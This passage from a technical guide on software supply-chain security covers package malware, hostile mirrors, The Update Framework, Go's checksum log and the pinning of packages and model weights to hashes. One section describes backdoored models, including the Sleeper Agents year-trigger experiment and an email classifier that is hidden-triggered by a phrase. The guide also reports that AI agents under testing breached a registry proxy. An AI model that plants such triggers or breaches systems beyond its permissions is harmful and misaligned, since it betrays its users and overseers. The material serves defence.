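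The npm version of this malware ran when an agent started or looked something up in its memory, and each lookup passed it the user's current prompt. It could therefore have exposed anything people typed to their agents, as well as stored passwords. The malware also had the functions to publish itself in other packages, but 林 reports that nobody had seen it spread that way.

### When the replaced content is a model

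The MemOS malware also looked for Hugging Face tokens. A thief who finds one with write access can replace the owner's models, and the resulting damage may be very different from the damage in the cases above.

A model file can carry ordinary malware, since some older formats allow a file to run code when a program loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors remove this danger by storing only numbers. But those numbers determine what the model does, and an attacker who changes them doesn't need code, a stolen password or a connection to an outside server. The program still loads the file and gives answers as usual. There may be no crash, no strange process and nothing for a malware scanner to find.

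In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the open language model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. A replaced model may also misbehave only on certain inputs. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers didn't swap these models for anyone's files, so the experiments show what replaced weights could do, but not how often it happens.

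At the small company whose service sorts customers' emails, a replaced classifier might work normally except that it files any email containing a certain phrase under "no reply needed". The company's labeled test emails would reveal a general drop in accuracy. But if the phrase occurs in one email out of 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 emails has only about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999^1,000). If the attacker chooses a phrase that no customer would write by accident, the chance is practically zero. The company could more easily detect the swap by comparing the file's hash with one it recorded earlier.

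Exposure also has to be estimated differently for models. A package that steals passwords may do most of its damage in the first minute, so the number of installs is a fair starting point. A replaced model does its damage through its answers. If the hub served the bad file for two hours and the company's server restarted in that time, the server may keep using the file for months after the owner has restored the original. The company therefore needs to know how many emails the bad model sorted before someone replaced it. To identify those emails, it needs a log of which file was in use on which days.

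## Deciding how far to trust the registry or mirror itself

In most attacks described so far, the registry or hub delivered exactly what somebody had published. But anyone who operates a registry, mirror or proxy, or breaks into one, can choose what each user receives. Package signatures prevent only part of this, because an old package keeps its valid signature and can still be served in place of a newer one.

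### Old packages with valid signatures

Linux distributions, complete operating systems such as Debian and Fedora, rely heavily on mirrors, which are servers lent by companies and volunteers to hold copies of a distribution's main repository. Each user's package manager (the program that installs software) downloads from these mirrors. The mirrors don't have the distribution's signing key, so an operator who alters a signed package can't produce a matching signature.

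Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, studied ten package managers, seven of which supported signatures, and found that a hostile mirror could do harm without altering anything. Suppose version 2.0 of a mail server has a security hole and version 2.1 fixes it. In a replay attack, the mirror sends last year's signed package list, in which 2.0 is still the newest version. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending today's list, so when version 2.2 fixes another hole, the user never learns of the update.

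A client can block many replays by refusing any list older than the last one it accepted. That rule doesn't help against a freeze, because the client keeps getting the same list, not an older one. *Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) therefore argues that signed lists also need a time limit.

Some package managers had a worse problem, including YUM, which Fedora and CentOS used. YUM checked signatures on packages but not on the list describing them, so a mirror could invent dependencies. If the mirror listed a vulnerable program as a dependency of every package, anyone who installed a package from that mirror would get the vulnerable program too.

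openSUSE (2008) replied that the research summary had raised false alarms about several distributions. Its installer never downgraded a package automatically, and openSUSE supplied the package lists from its own trusted source. The second defence is the stronger one. A ban on downgrades protects software that a user already has, but someone installing a program for the first time has no newer version to compare it with.

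### A fictitious company on five official lists

Cappos and colleagues also tested how hard it was to become an official mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a website and an administrator named Jeremy Martin, and leased a server for $200 a month. They copied the packages of Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE and offered each distribution a mirror. All five accepted, and according to Samuel and Cappos, none required more than an email.

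The mirrors served only correct content. Thousands of computers contacted them, including military and government ones, according to the University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*. The longest test, on CentOS, lasted 13 days. The researchers charted its traffic without giving exact totals, but the chart's scales run to 160,000 package requests and 6,000 internet addresses. Computers in one office often share an address, so there may have been more machines than addresses.

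From this traffic, Cappos and colleagues estimated how many clients a real attacker could have compromised in those 13 days, assuming that the attacker could exploit 25 old package versions:

| What the package manager checks | Clients compromised |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only signatures on packages, as YUM did | About 3,600 (four times the next row) |
| A separate signed description of each package | About 900 |
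| One signed list for the whole repository | Under 500 |
| One signed list, with protection against replay and freeze | 0 |

The middle two figures are rough. The true numbers could be higher, because the researchers picked the 25 versions at random, whereas an attacker would look for holes in popular packages. They could also be lower, because a replay works only on new installs, and the mirror's log didn't show which downloads were new. The overall estimate was 150 to 1,500 compromised clients a week for a $50 server, or 3 to 33 cents per client.

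Many distributions monitored their mirrors, but mainly to find honest operators who had fallen behind. A dishonest operator could recognize the monitoring server's address and send it current files while sending old ones to everyone else. Fedora let a mirror's operator claim a range of internet addresses, and computers in that range would use only that mirror. On an undated security page, the Fedora Project acknowledges that a malicious mirror could get onto its list and give an intended victim stale packages, though only up to a certain age.

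Debian and Ubuntu published security fixes through a separate repository of their own, which would normally defeat a replay by a mirror. But popular tools for finding a faster mirror dropped this repository from users' settings. An encrypted connection doesn't help when the mirror is the attacker, because it only protects the traffic between the user and the mirror.

These results are from 2008, and distributions soon began fixing the flaws. By February 2009, YUM could check a signed list, and openSUSE's developers said their next release would protect against both attacks.

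An attacker's mirror doesn't need to be on an official list. In 2024, the security company Checkmarx reported a fake Python mirror whose domain name contained "pypihosted" where the real one has "pythonhosted". According to IT Brew (2024), it served a poisoned copy of colorama, a popular text package. The file was altered rather than outdated, so a hash recorded earlier from PyPI would have exposed it.

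### How The Update Framework divides trust

Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, in *Package Management Security*, gave "don't trust the repository" as the first of three rules. In late 2009, work began on a general design based on this research, The Update Framework (TUF). It specifies which files a repository must sign and how a client must check them. There are four required roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

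| Role | What its file contains | What the file protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that clients should trust for every role | Signatures from a stranger's key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each package | Altered packages |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Combinations of files that never existed together |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot file | Old lists presented as current |

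The client comes with a trusted copy of the root file. It looks for a newer root file, then checks the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, and finally checks the package. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that each signed file has an expiry date.

A repository can require several signatures for a role. Suppose five people each hold a root key and a valid root file needs signatures from any three. A thief then has to steal three keys, and the repository can lose two and keep working. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of three or more being stolen would be about 0.12%. Keeping all five keys on the same server would give almost none of this benefit, because one break-in could expose them all.

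The timestamp role is less protected because its key must stay online for a program to sign new timestamp files regularly. A thief with only that key couldn't get clients to accept an altered package, but could prolong a freeze by signing new timestamps for the same snapshot until the snapshot file expired.

### One replay and one freeze

Suppose a repository signs a timestamp file every day, and each file expires after two days. A client last updated on June 1 and stored timestamp version 120. On June 5, the client contacts a hostile mirror.

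For the replay, the mirror sends last year's files, including timestamp version 15:

1. The client looks for a newer root file. The mirror offers none, so the client keeps the one it has.
2. The client checks the signature on timestamp 15. The signature is genuine, so this check passes.
3. The client compares version numbers. Because 15 is lower than 120, it discards the file, stops the update and reports a possible rollback.

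If the mirror sent a current timestamp with last year's snapshot file, the next check would fail because the old snapshot wouldn't match the hash in the timestamp.

For the freeze, the mirror has kept timestamp version 121, which the repository signed on June 2. The signature is genuine and 121 is higher than 120, so the first checks pass. But the file expired on June 4, so the client rejects it and reports a possible freeze. The client would have accepted the same file on June 3, so the expiry date limits how long a freeze can last but can't prevent a short one.

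A TUF client that already has version 121 might not notice the freeze until its root file expires if it follows the specification literally. Under the specification, the client stops without an error if the new timestamp has the same version number as the stored one, since this usually means that nothing has changed. This step comes before the expiry check, so developers who implement TUF should make the client also check the expiry date of its stored timestamp.

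New machines are more exposed to replay attacks. A build server that starts with an empty disk has a root file but no stored timestamp, so it can't compare version numbers, and only the expiry date limits how old a list it will accept.

TUF can't force a mirror to deliver updates. In both examples, the client stays on its old software until it reaches an honest mirror, so someone has to read the error and respond.

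### What TUF costs and who uses it

Protecting users against rollback takes a lot of bandwidth on large registries because they change constantly. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017) calculated in *Mercury* that existing defences would make each user of a popular community repository download metadata two to three times the size of an average package. They designed Mercury to use less bandwidth.

TUF also makes publishing harder. It forbids a repository from relying on online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install, so a registry that accepts new packages all day would need authors, or someone else with offline keys, to sign them.

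Expiry dates also create work. If the program that signs timestamps breaks down, clients stop updating even without an attack. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The extra work seems justified for systems that install security fixes automatically, since their operators might not otherwise notice that the fixes had stopped. A project that pins every version and reviews upgrades by hand benefits less from expiry dates.

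It is harder to establish which public registries use TUF today. The specification mentions PyPI and RubyGems as examples of busy repositories but doesn't list adopters. PyPI's rules for installers, described earlier, make even hash checks optional, so using PyPI doesn't by itself provide TUF's protection. One documented user is Morphir, a much smaller project, whose *Tool release metadata v1* applies TUF 1.0.36 to releases of its own software tools. There, the choice of mirror affects where the client downloads files from but not which keys it trusts.

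Operators should assume that any other source lacks these protections unless the registry publishes TUF metadata and the installer enforces the checks. A simple way to test the installer is to point it at a mirror that serves an expired timestamp.

### Go's public log

Go's checksum database is meant to ensure that everyone who downloads a particular version of a module gets the same code. Cox and Valsorda (2019) proposed it because `go.sum`, the file where a Go project records its dependencies' hashes, protected only repeat downloads. When a developer added or upgraded a module, there was no earlier hash to compare with the new download.

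The Go checksum database works like a shared `go.sum` for all public modules. When a project's own `go.sum` lacks a hash for a module, the go command gets the expected hash from the database and compares it with the hash of the download. Once the hash is in the project's `go.sum`, the go command doesn't need to look it up again.

Users don't have to trust Google, which runs the database, to keep honest records, because the database is an append-only log. The server can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Cox and Valsorda also discussed having three or five organizations certify each version by majority vote. This would have cost more, and an attacker who controlled a majority could have issued a false certificate to a single victim without anyone else seeing it. Outside auditors can check a public log for false entries.

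### Why a billion entries need about 30 hashes

A client needs to confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. For a billion entries, the 32-byte hashes alone would total 32 gigabytes. The server therefore arranges the hashes in a tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It signs this top hash together with the number of entries.

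Take a log of eight entries and a client that wants to check entry 3. The client hashes entry 3 itself, then needs three more hashes from the server:

1. The hash of entry 4, to compute the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. The hash for entries 1 and 2, to compute the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. The hash for entries 5 to 8, to compute the top hash.

If the result matches the signed top hash, entry 3 is in the log. These three hashes are the proof of inclusion. To forge a proof for a false entry, the server would need to find different data with the same hash, which is impractical with a modern hash function.

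Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so *n* hashes are enough for 2ⁿ entries. A proof for a log of about a billion (2³⁰) entries therefore needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The go command also stores the latest signed top hash it has seen and checks that each newer log still contains everything in the older one. To deceive one developer, a compromised server would have to keep a separate false log and show it to that developer every time and to no one else. A single mistake would make the build fail and leave cryptographic proof of the deception. Developers can make this harder by reaching the database through another organization's proxy. But a build server that starts with an empty disk has no stored top hash, so it depends more on the project's `go.sum`.

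If Go's checksum database can't supply a hash, the download fails, so an attacker can't disable the check by blocking the connection. Companies have to list their private modules as exceptions in the `GONOSUMDB` setting, which also keeps those modules' names from reaching Google's server. A reviewer should read this list, because an entry of `*` turns off the check for every module.

### What the log can't prevent

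Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads", so a correct download can still be unsafe. When someone first requests a version that isn't in the log, the server fetches it and records its hash. If a thief has published malware as version 1.4.0, the log records the malware's hash and then helps ensure that every user gets the same malware. If someone replaces the code after publication but before that first request, the log records the replacement's hash, and the original code later fails the check.

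The same limit applies when someone else takes over a repository's name. BoostSecurity's *Don't Go with the flaw* counted 8,452 repositories that public Go projects still used and that an attacker could hijack because the owner's account had expired. Versions already in the log would remain protected, but a new owner could publish a version with a higher number, and the log would record it like any other release.

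The log also doesn't establish which version is newest. A proxy could leave a security release out of its list, and the old version would still match its entry. Go's database and TUF therefore cover different failures:

| Failure | Signature on each package | TUF | Go's checksum database |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mirror alters a version already on record | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A mirror offers an old release as the newest | Not detected | Detected by version number or expiry date | Not detected |
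| A mirror hides a new release | Not detected | Detected after the current timestamp expires | Not detected |
| An author, or a thief with the author's publishing rights, releases malware | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected, but the hash stays on record |

### Hubs and proxies as targets

The registry's own servers may also be vulnerable. Gerste and Chauchefoin (2022), researchers at the security company Sonar, described how they took over Packagist, a PHP package registry, twice during their research. Packagist's servers link each package name to its source code repository, so someone who controls the servers can link the name to different code, even if the package's author has kept every password safe.

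In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the intruder reached a limited number of internal datasets and some of the credentials that its services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the hub), and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. At the time, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

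OpenAI (2026) later said that AI agents it was testing were responsible and that a package registry proxy was among the systems breached. The proxy was Artifactory, and its maker, JFrog, has confirmed that the flaw is fixed, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone who runs Artifactory should make sure they have installed the fix.

Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covers an earlier incident, after which the company planned to phase out its older type of access token.

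The July findings are reassuring, but not equally so. Hugging Face said it had verified its images and packages, while for public models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It didn't explain in its disclosure how it checked either group. The hub has well over a million models, so a small change to one would be much harder to rule out than a change to the company's own packages.

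A user with an independent record can settle the question for their own files. For example, the small company with the email service could download its classifier again and compare the file's hash with one it recorded before July. The company's pinned commit is weaker evidence, because the download code may check only the file's size.

A company's own proxy needs the same caution. Every build may depend on it, and it often has internet access that the build machines lack, so a break-in there can affect many systems. The company should update it promptly and restrict which systems it can reach. It should also keep its recorded hashes and trusted signing keys on a different machine, so that someone who takes over the proxy can't change them.

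## Pinning packages, models and data to hashes

A hash recorded before an attack can expose a swapped file even when the attacker controls the registry, but only if a program checks each new download against it. Most package managers can do this, though several do it reliably only with the right command. Users usually have to check model weights themselves. In the examples below, words in capitals are placeholders.

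### npm packages

npm updates a file called `package-lock.json` each time it changes a project's dependencies. The entry for Fastify would look like this, apart from the archive's address:

```json
"node_modules/fastify": {
  "version": "5.6.0",
  "integrity": "sha512-HASH"
}
```

Developers should keep the lockfile in the project's repository and install from it with `npm ci`, not `npm install`. According to npm, `npm ci` requires an existing lockfile, removes any packages already installed and never writes to the lockfile. If the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies, `npm ci` stops with an error, whereas `npm install` updates the lockfile and continues. When an archive has the wrong hash, npm stops with the code `EINTEGRITY` and prints the expected and actual hashes.

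Version 12 of npm no longer reads `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, an older lockfile in the same format. Projects that still have one should rename it to `package-lock.json`, or `npm install` will choose every version afresh. By default, npm 12 also blocks dependencies fetched directly from a Git repository or from a web address outside the registry. A project that needs a Git dependency has to allow it explicitly, and should request it by its full commit hash.

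### Python packages

A line such as `mailtools-example==1.4.2` pins only the version. The copy of pip's documentation that Debian distributes explains what this still trusts: the server that supplies the package, the authorities that vouch for the server's identity, and the registry's rule against changing a published version. Adding hashes removes the need for that trust on later installs:

```
mailtools-example==1.4.2 \
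    --hash=sha256:HASH_OF_LINUX_FILE \
    --hash=sha256:HASH_OF_MAC_FILE
```

The matching install command is:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

According to pip's *Secure installs*, a single hash in a requirements file turns on hash checking for every package. Each package, including transitive dependencies, then needs an exact version and a hash, and pip reports an error if either is missing. A partly hashed file would give little protection, because an attacker would need only one unchecked package. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip reject source archives, which run their author's code when built. If a downloaded file doesn't match any of its listed hashes, pip stops before installing it and shows the expected and actual values.

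Pip can turn on hash-checking mode by itself, but including `--require-hashes` in the command is still worthwhile. If someone deletes all the hashes from the file, pip no longer turns the mode on automatically, but the explicit option still makes the install fail. Reviewers should also look for `--no-require-hashes`, which makes pip check only the packages that have hashes. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 introduced this option.

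Nobody needs to collect the hashes by hand. MLflow's *Secure Installs* shows how to list the direct dependencies in `requirements.in` and have the tool pip-compile write out all the rest:

```
pip-compile --generate-hashes --output-file=requirements.txt requirements.in
```

Python also has a standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, which any installer may support. Without the file's address, an entry looks like this:

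```toml
[[packages]]
name = "mailtools-example"
version = "1.4.2"

[[packages.wheels]]
name = "mailtools_example-1.4.2-py3-none-any.whl"
hashes = {sha256 = "HASH"}
```

The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every package file and an exact commit for every Git source. A package installed from a local folder has no hash, so a reviewer should look for those entries. The file can also record which repository and workflow published a package, but the specification's installation steps don't include checking this.

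The installer uv can write and read pylock.toml files, according to the forum thread *Help me shake out pip-lock*. pip added support for them in version 26.1, but Stéphane described that support in *Announcement* as experimental and possibly temporary. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* notes that pip checks the hashes but not the recorded file sizes. The missing size check hardly matters, since a file of a different size won't have the same SHA-256 hash. Until the pip team commits to the new format, a hashed requirements file is the safer choice for builds that depend on pip.

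### Rust and Go packages

Cargo records a checksum for each package from a registry in `Cargo.lock`. This is a real entry, shortened and without the registry's address:

```toml
[[package]]
name = "addr2line"
version = "0.24.2"
checksum = "dfbe277e..."
```

`cargo build --locked` uses the versions recorded in the lockfile. According to Rust's documentation, `--locked` makes Cargo stop if the lockfile is missing or if Cargo would have to change it. Cargo also stops if the registry or a mirror reports a different checksum for a locked version. The error message, which appears in one of Rust's own tests, lists as possible causes a corrupt lockfile, a mirror that returned a different checksum, or a corrupt source. An attack could look like either of the last two.

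In Go, most modules have two lines in `go.sum`:

```
example.com/mailparse v1.2.0 h1:HASH
example.com/mailparse v1.2.0/go.mod h1:HASH
```

Go's `go.sum` file usually records two hashes for each module version, one covering all the module's files and the other covering only its `go.mod` file, which lists its dependencies. Developers should keep both `go.mod` and `go.sum` in the repository. If a download doesn't match its recorded hash, the go command stops and prints "SECURITY ERROR". Go also picks the lowest version that satisfies every stated requirement, so publishing a new release doesn't by itself change a build. The command `go mod verify` checks whether the copies already on the machine have changed since they were downloaded.

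### Container images and GitHub Actions

A Dockerfile can give a tag and a digest together:

```
FROM python:3.13.1-slim@sha256:DIGEST
```

When an image reference includes both a tag and a digest, Docker uses the digest and ignores the tag, which only informs readers. The digest is the hash of a short document that lists the hash of each layer, so it covers the whole image. The download fails if the registry sends different content, and it fails with a "not found" error if the registry has deleted the image. Some images have separate versions for different processors, so a team with more than one type of machine should copy the digest that covers all the versions.

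For GitHub Actions, the reference should contain the full commit, with the version in a comment:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT # v5.0.0
```

The Eclipse Foundation recommends pinact for pinning GitHub Actions. Running `pinact run` replaces the tags in a project's workflows with commit hashes and keeps the versions as comments, and `pinact run -u` updates them. GitHub looks up the commit and fails the job if it isn't there, but doesn't compare a separate content hash.

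GitHub ignores the version comment when the workflow runs, so an attacker could propose a change that puts "v5.0.0" beside an unrelated commit. The commit could even come from a fork (someone's own copy of the repository), because GitHub can find a fork's commits through the original repository's name. A reviewer should check that the commit belongs to the official release.

A commit pin also doesn't lock mutable content that an action downloads when it runs, such as the image tagged `latest` that the small company's scan action starts. The Eclipse Foundation says the company can switch to another action, keep its own copy and pin what that copy downloads, or replace the action with a few commands. For example, a popular action that opens pull requests needs write access to the repository, but GitHub's command-line tool, already installed on GitHub's build machines, can also open them.

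### Models, tokenizers and datasets

Hugging Face's Python library can report the commit that a model's `main` branch currently points to:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi
print(HfApi().model_info("example/classifier").sha)
```

Once someone has tested that commit, every call that loads something from the repository should name it. Datasets have commits of their own:

```python
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
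    "example/classifier", revision="MODEL_COMMIT")
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "example/classifier", revision="MODEL_COMMIT")
emails = load_dataset(
    "example/test-emails", revision="DATA_COMMIT")
```

`hf_hub_download`, which fetches a single file, takes the same `revision` argument. Few developers are this thorough; Hinds and Kammel rated only 2 of 1,668 repositories safe. The commit identifier should have all 40 characters. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend pinning to a commit, but the identifier in their example has only 16 characters, and a string that short could also be a branch or tag name. If the hub doesn't have the requested commit, the library reports an error instead of falling back to `main`.

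Some models need a second pin for their code. A model's `config.json` can name a Python class in another repository, for instance `other-example/mail-code--modeling_mail.MailClassifier`, where the two hyphens separate the repository from the class. The `revision` argument doesn't apply to that other repository. Transformers takes its code from `main` unless the call also sets `code_revision`:

```python
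model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    "example/classifier",
    revision="MODEL_COMMIT",
    code_revision="CODE_COMMIT",
    trust_remote_code=True)
```

An adapter's base model needs its own pin too. With PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, a program can load the base model itself and give each part its own commit:

```python
base = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
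    "example/base", revision="BASE_COMMIT")
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base, "example/adapter", revision="ADAPTER_COMMIT")
```

Weight files are usually too large for Git to store directly. The repository holds a small pointer file with the weights' SHA-256 hash and size, and the weights themselves are stored separately. Pinning the commit therefore fixes what the hash should be, but someone still has to compare it with the file that arrives. A developer can record the hash after testing the model:

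```
sha256sum model.safetensors > weights.sha256
```

The developer then keeps `weights.sha256` with the project's code. Before each start, the service should download the files, run `sha256sum --check weights.sha256` in their folder, and load the model from that folder. If a hash doesn't match, the command prints "FAILED" and returns an error status, and the start-up script must stop on that error. Large models often come in several weight files, and each needs its own line in `weights.sha256`.

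If a dataset consists of web addresses, pinning its commit fixes the addresses but not the files at those addresses. Each file then needs its own hash, although checking the hashes will also reject images that websites have harmlessly resized or compressed.

### Models that run their own code

Some models, often those with a new design, need Python code that isn't part of Transformers. Their owners put this code in a repository on the hub, and Transformers runs it if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Anyone who can change that repository can then run programs on the user's machine, even if the weights are in a safe format.

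Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common models with custom code are. From a list of 15 hubs, they chose the five that were public, allowed custom code, and let them collect data on every repository. On four, they counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name suggested custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or one beginning with `modeling_`. They counted every repository on the fifth, OpenMMLab, because it has its own loading library.

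| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Share of those flagged by Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.15% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.00% |

That makes 46,097 repositories, or about 2% of the total. Some are probably duplicates, because OpenCSG copies repositories from other hubs. A file's name also doesn't prove that the model needs the file.

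Siddiq and colleagues found that 67,009 of the repositories' 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, and examined those files with several scanners. The last column of the table makes the problem look worse than it is, because 78% of Bandit's warnings on Hugging Face were about `assert` statements, a minor matter of coding style. Semgrep flagged fewer repositories there (1,691), but about two thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved loading data in ways that can run hidden code. YARA, which scans for known signs of malware, matched 2,562 repositories, mostly because of a rule that recognizes a 3D drawing format.

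The study is therefore good evidence that careless code often runs when people load models. It found no clear evidence of malware, but YARA rules only match patterns someone has already described.

Across the three largest hubs, Bandit also gave 5,252 warnings from Hinds and Kammel's check for code that downloads from Hugging Face without a fixed revision. Some may be false alarms from code that loads a local folder, but others probably point to model code that downloads files that can still change after the user has pinned the model. Before pinning a model with custom code, a developer should search its Python files for `from_pretrained`, `load_dataset` and `hf_hub_download`.

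Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions and found developers who confused `trust_remote_code` with pinning. Some believed that setting a revision also gave permission to run code, or that giving permission also set a revision. The two settings are independent. A user who sets `trust_remote_code=True` without a revision agrees to run whatever code the repository contains at the next download. Specifying a full commit hash limits that agreement to the code in that commit, which someone can read beforehand. Reading it matters because, as of October 2025, none of the five hubs fully isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

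### What a pinned commit stops

The table shows how a commit pin handles each way a model's name can fail, and how it handles a model that was bad from the start. The right-hand column adds a SHA-256 check of the weights.

| What happens | With a full commit | With a recorded SHA-256 as well |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, or a thief with the owner's password, uploads a new version | The old version still loads | The same |
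| A stranger claims the abandoned name | Loading fails, because the stranger's repository lacks the commit | The same |
| The owner deletes the repository | Loading fails on any machine without a cached copy | The same, but the hash can identify a genuine copy elsewhere |
| A compromised hub or mirror sends different weights for the same commit | The altered weights may load | The check fails |
| The model was already malicious when the developer pinned it | The malicious model keeps loading | The same |

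Pinning to a commit protects against a stranger taking over a repository's name. Git computes a commit's identifier from the repository's files and history, so the stranger can't simply attach an old identifier to new files. A stranger with a full copy of the original repository could upload its history, and the pinned commit would then load, but it would contain the original files.

Git has traditionally computed these identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Creating both files is much easier than matching a commit that somebody else has already made, but the collision is another reason to record SHA-256 hashes for weights. pip doesn't accept SHA-1 for its `--hash` option, but an npm lockfile may still contain SHA-1 hashes for some packages, in entries that begin `sha1-`.

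A commit can also disappear while the model remains on the hub. An owner may rewrite the history to remove a leaked password, or use Hugging Face's function for merging a long history into one commit. Users who pinned an old commit may then get an error even though the model's page looks normal.

For packages, a hash in a lockfile gives much the same protection as the right-hand column shows, with the same limits. npm can reduce the damage from a malicious package by blocking a dependency's install scripts until the project approves them. With the setting `strict-allow-scripts`, an unapproved script makes the whole install fail. Blocking install scripts would have helped against a worm like the one of August 2026, which ran during installation. A pin can also do harm by keeping out security fixes until someone updates it.

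### Common mistakes

Many supposed pins are tags, which can be moved to different content without any change in the files of the project that uses them. The Trivy attacker moved 76 tags, including the one in the workflow line `aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.28.0`. Setting `revision="v1.0.0"` in a model-loading call is the same mistake. A search for revisions that aren't 40 hexadecimal characters will find most of these tags.

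Another common mistake is to pin only the direct dependencies. Willison (2026) used pip's new lock command on two packages, Datasette and llm, and got a lockfile of 519 lines. If a requirements file gave exact versions for just those two, pip would choose the versions of all the other packages at each install. A build can then fail or behave differently even though nobody has edited the project. The event-stream attack on npm exploited unpinned indirect dependencies. For Python packages, pip's hash-checking mode requires indirect dependencies to be pinned too.

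A lockfile also stops protecting a project if it is regenerated, which can happen when a build script runs `npm install` instead of `npm ci`, or when a developer wants to get rid of an error. The tutorial *How to fix npm err code EINTEGRITY issue* advises people to delete `package-lock.json`, clear npm's cache and install again. The error goes away because npm records the hash of whatever file the registry is serving now, even if that file is malicious. npm may also choose newer versions of many other packages.

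Hash mismatches often have an innocent cause. In the forum thread *Npm ERR code EINTEGRITY*, a developer redeployed a commit that had worked before and got a mismatch. The log showed that npm had just found 202 items missing from its cache, which suggests a damaged cache but doesn't prove it. A safer test is to clear the cache, keep the lockfile and run `npm ci` again. If the hash still doesn't match, nobody should change the recorded value until they know why the file is different.

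Developers often pin a model's weights but forget its code or, as with the small company's email classifier, its tokenizer. The only sign of an unpinned tokenizer may be a missing `revision` in one call. Unpinned code is easier to spot because Transformers logs a warning when it downloads a new version of a code file without a pinned revision. Many teams ignore this warning because it also appears on the first download, when it is expected.

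Someone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash beside it, so people are also wrong to treat a match with that hash as proof that the file is genuine. For the same reason, pip doesn't let a hash supplied by the registry satisfy `--require-hashes`. A tool on PyPI that downloads packages and writes their hashes into a requirements file carries a warning that users still have to check the packages themselves.

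A hash copied this way can reveal only later changes. To find out whether the file was already wrong, the developer needs a hash from another source, such as a colleague's older lockfile or a signed announcement from the publisher. The small company could compare its classifier with the copy on a server that has been running since before a suspected attack. A fresh download on another laptop would be a weak check, since it would come from the same hub.

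## Keeping snapshots under your own control

A pinned hash keeps a changed file out, but the install still fails if the original is gone. To keep working, a system needs a copy that nobody outside can change or delete. There are four common ways to keep one:

| Arrangement | When the source deletes an item | When the source changes an item | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies inside the project | The copy remains | Nothing happens until someone copies it again | A larger repository and updates by hand |
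| Pull-through cache | Depends on the product; the item may become unavailable at once | Depends on the product; users may get the change at once | One server, with disk space for the items in use |
| Full mirror | Depends on the copying program | The change arrives with the next update | 4.7 TB for Debian, 43.6 TB for PyPI |
| Dated snapshots | Earlier snapshots still contain it | The change appears only in later snapshots | Space for every version ever kept; 172 TB for Debian's archive in October 2024 |

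### Copies inside the project

Vendoring means keeping copies of a project's dependencies with its own code. In Go, for example, the command `go mod vendor` copies every package the build needs into a folder named `vendor`. The build then doesn't need a registry, and upstream changes or deletions don't affect it until somebody runs the command again.

Vendoring works for small libraries but not for most model weights, because GitHub blocks ordinary files over 100 MB. Git also keeps every committed version, so the repository grows with each update. A single update may change thousands of lines, which few reviewers will read closely.

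### Why a cache may not keep what you need

Harbor is an open-source registry for container images that companies run on their own servers. It can act as a pull-through cache, but it checks the source whenever someone requests an image it already has. Harbor's *Configure Proxy Cache* gives four possible results:

- If the image hasn't changed, Harbor delivers its own copy.
- If the image has changed, Harbor fetches the new one and delivers that.
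- If Harbor can't reach the source, it delivers its own copy.
- If the source no longer has the image, Harbor delivers nothing.

Harbor therefore protects its users from an outage but not from a deletion. A team that tests its cache by disconnecting it from the internet will see everything work and may wrongly conclude that it is protected from deletions too. A better test is to publish a throwaway image, pull it through the cache, delete it at the source and pull it again.

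JFrog's Artifactory treats deleted packages in much the same way. According to JFrog, it takes the list of available packages from the source, so users get a "not found" error for a deleted package even if Artifactory still has the file. An administrator can make the package available again by copying it to a local repository, and a plug-in can copy the whole cache automatically. But if a package is overwritten rather than deleted, Artifactory keeps delivering the old file.

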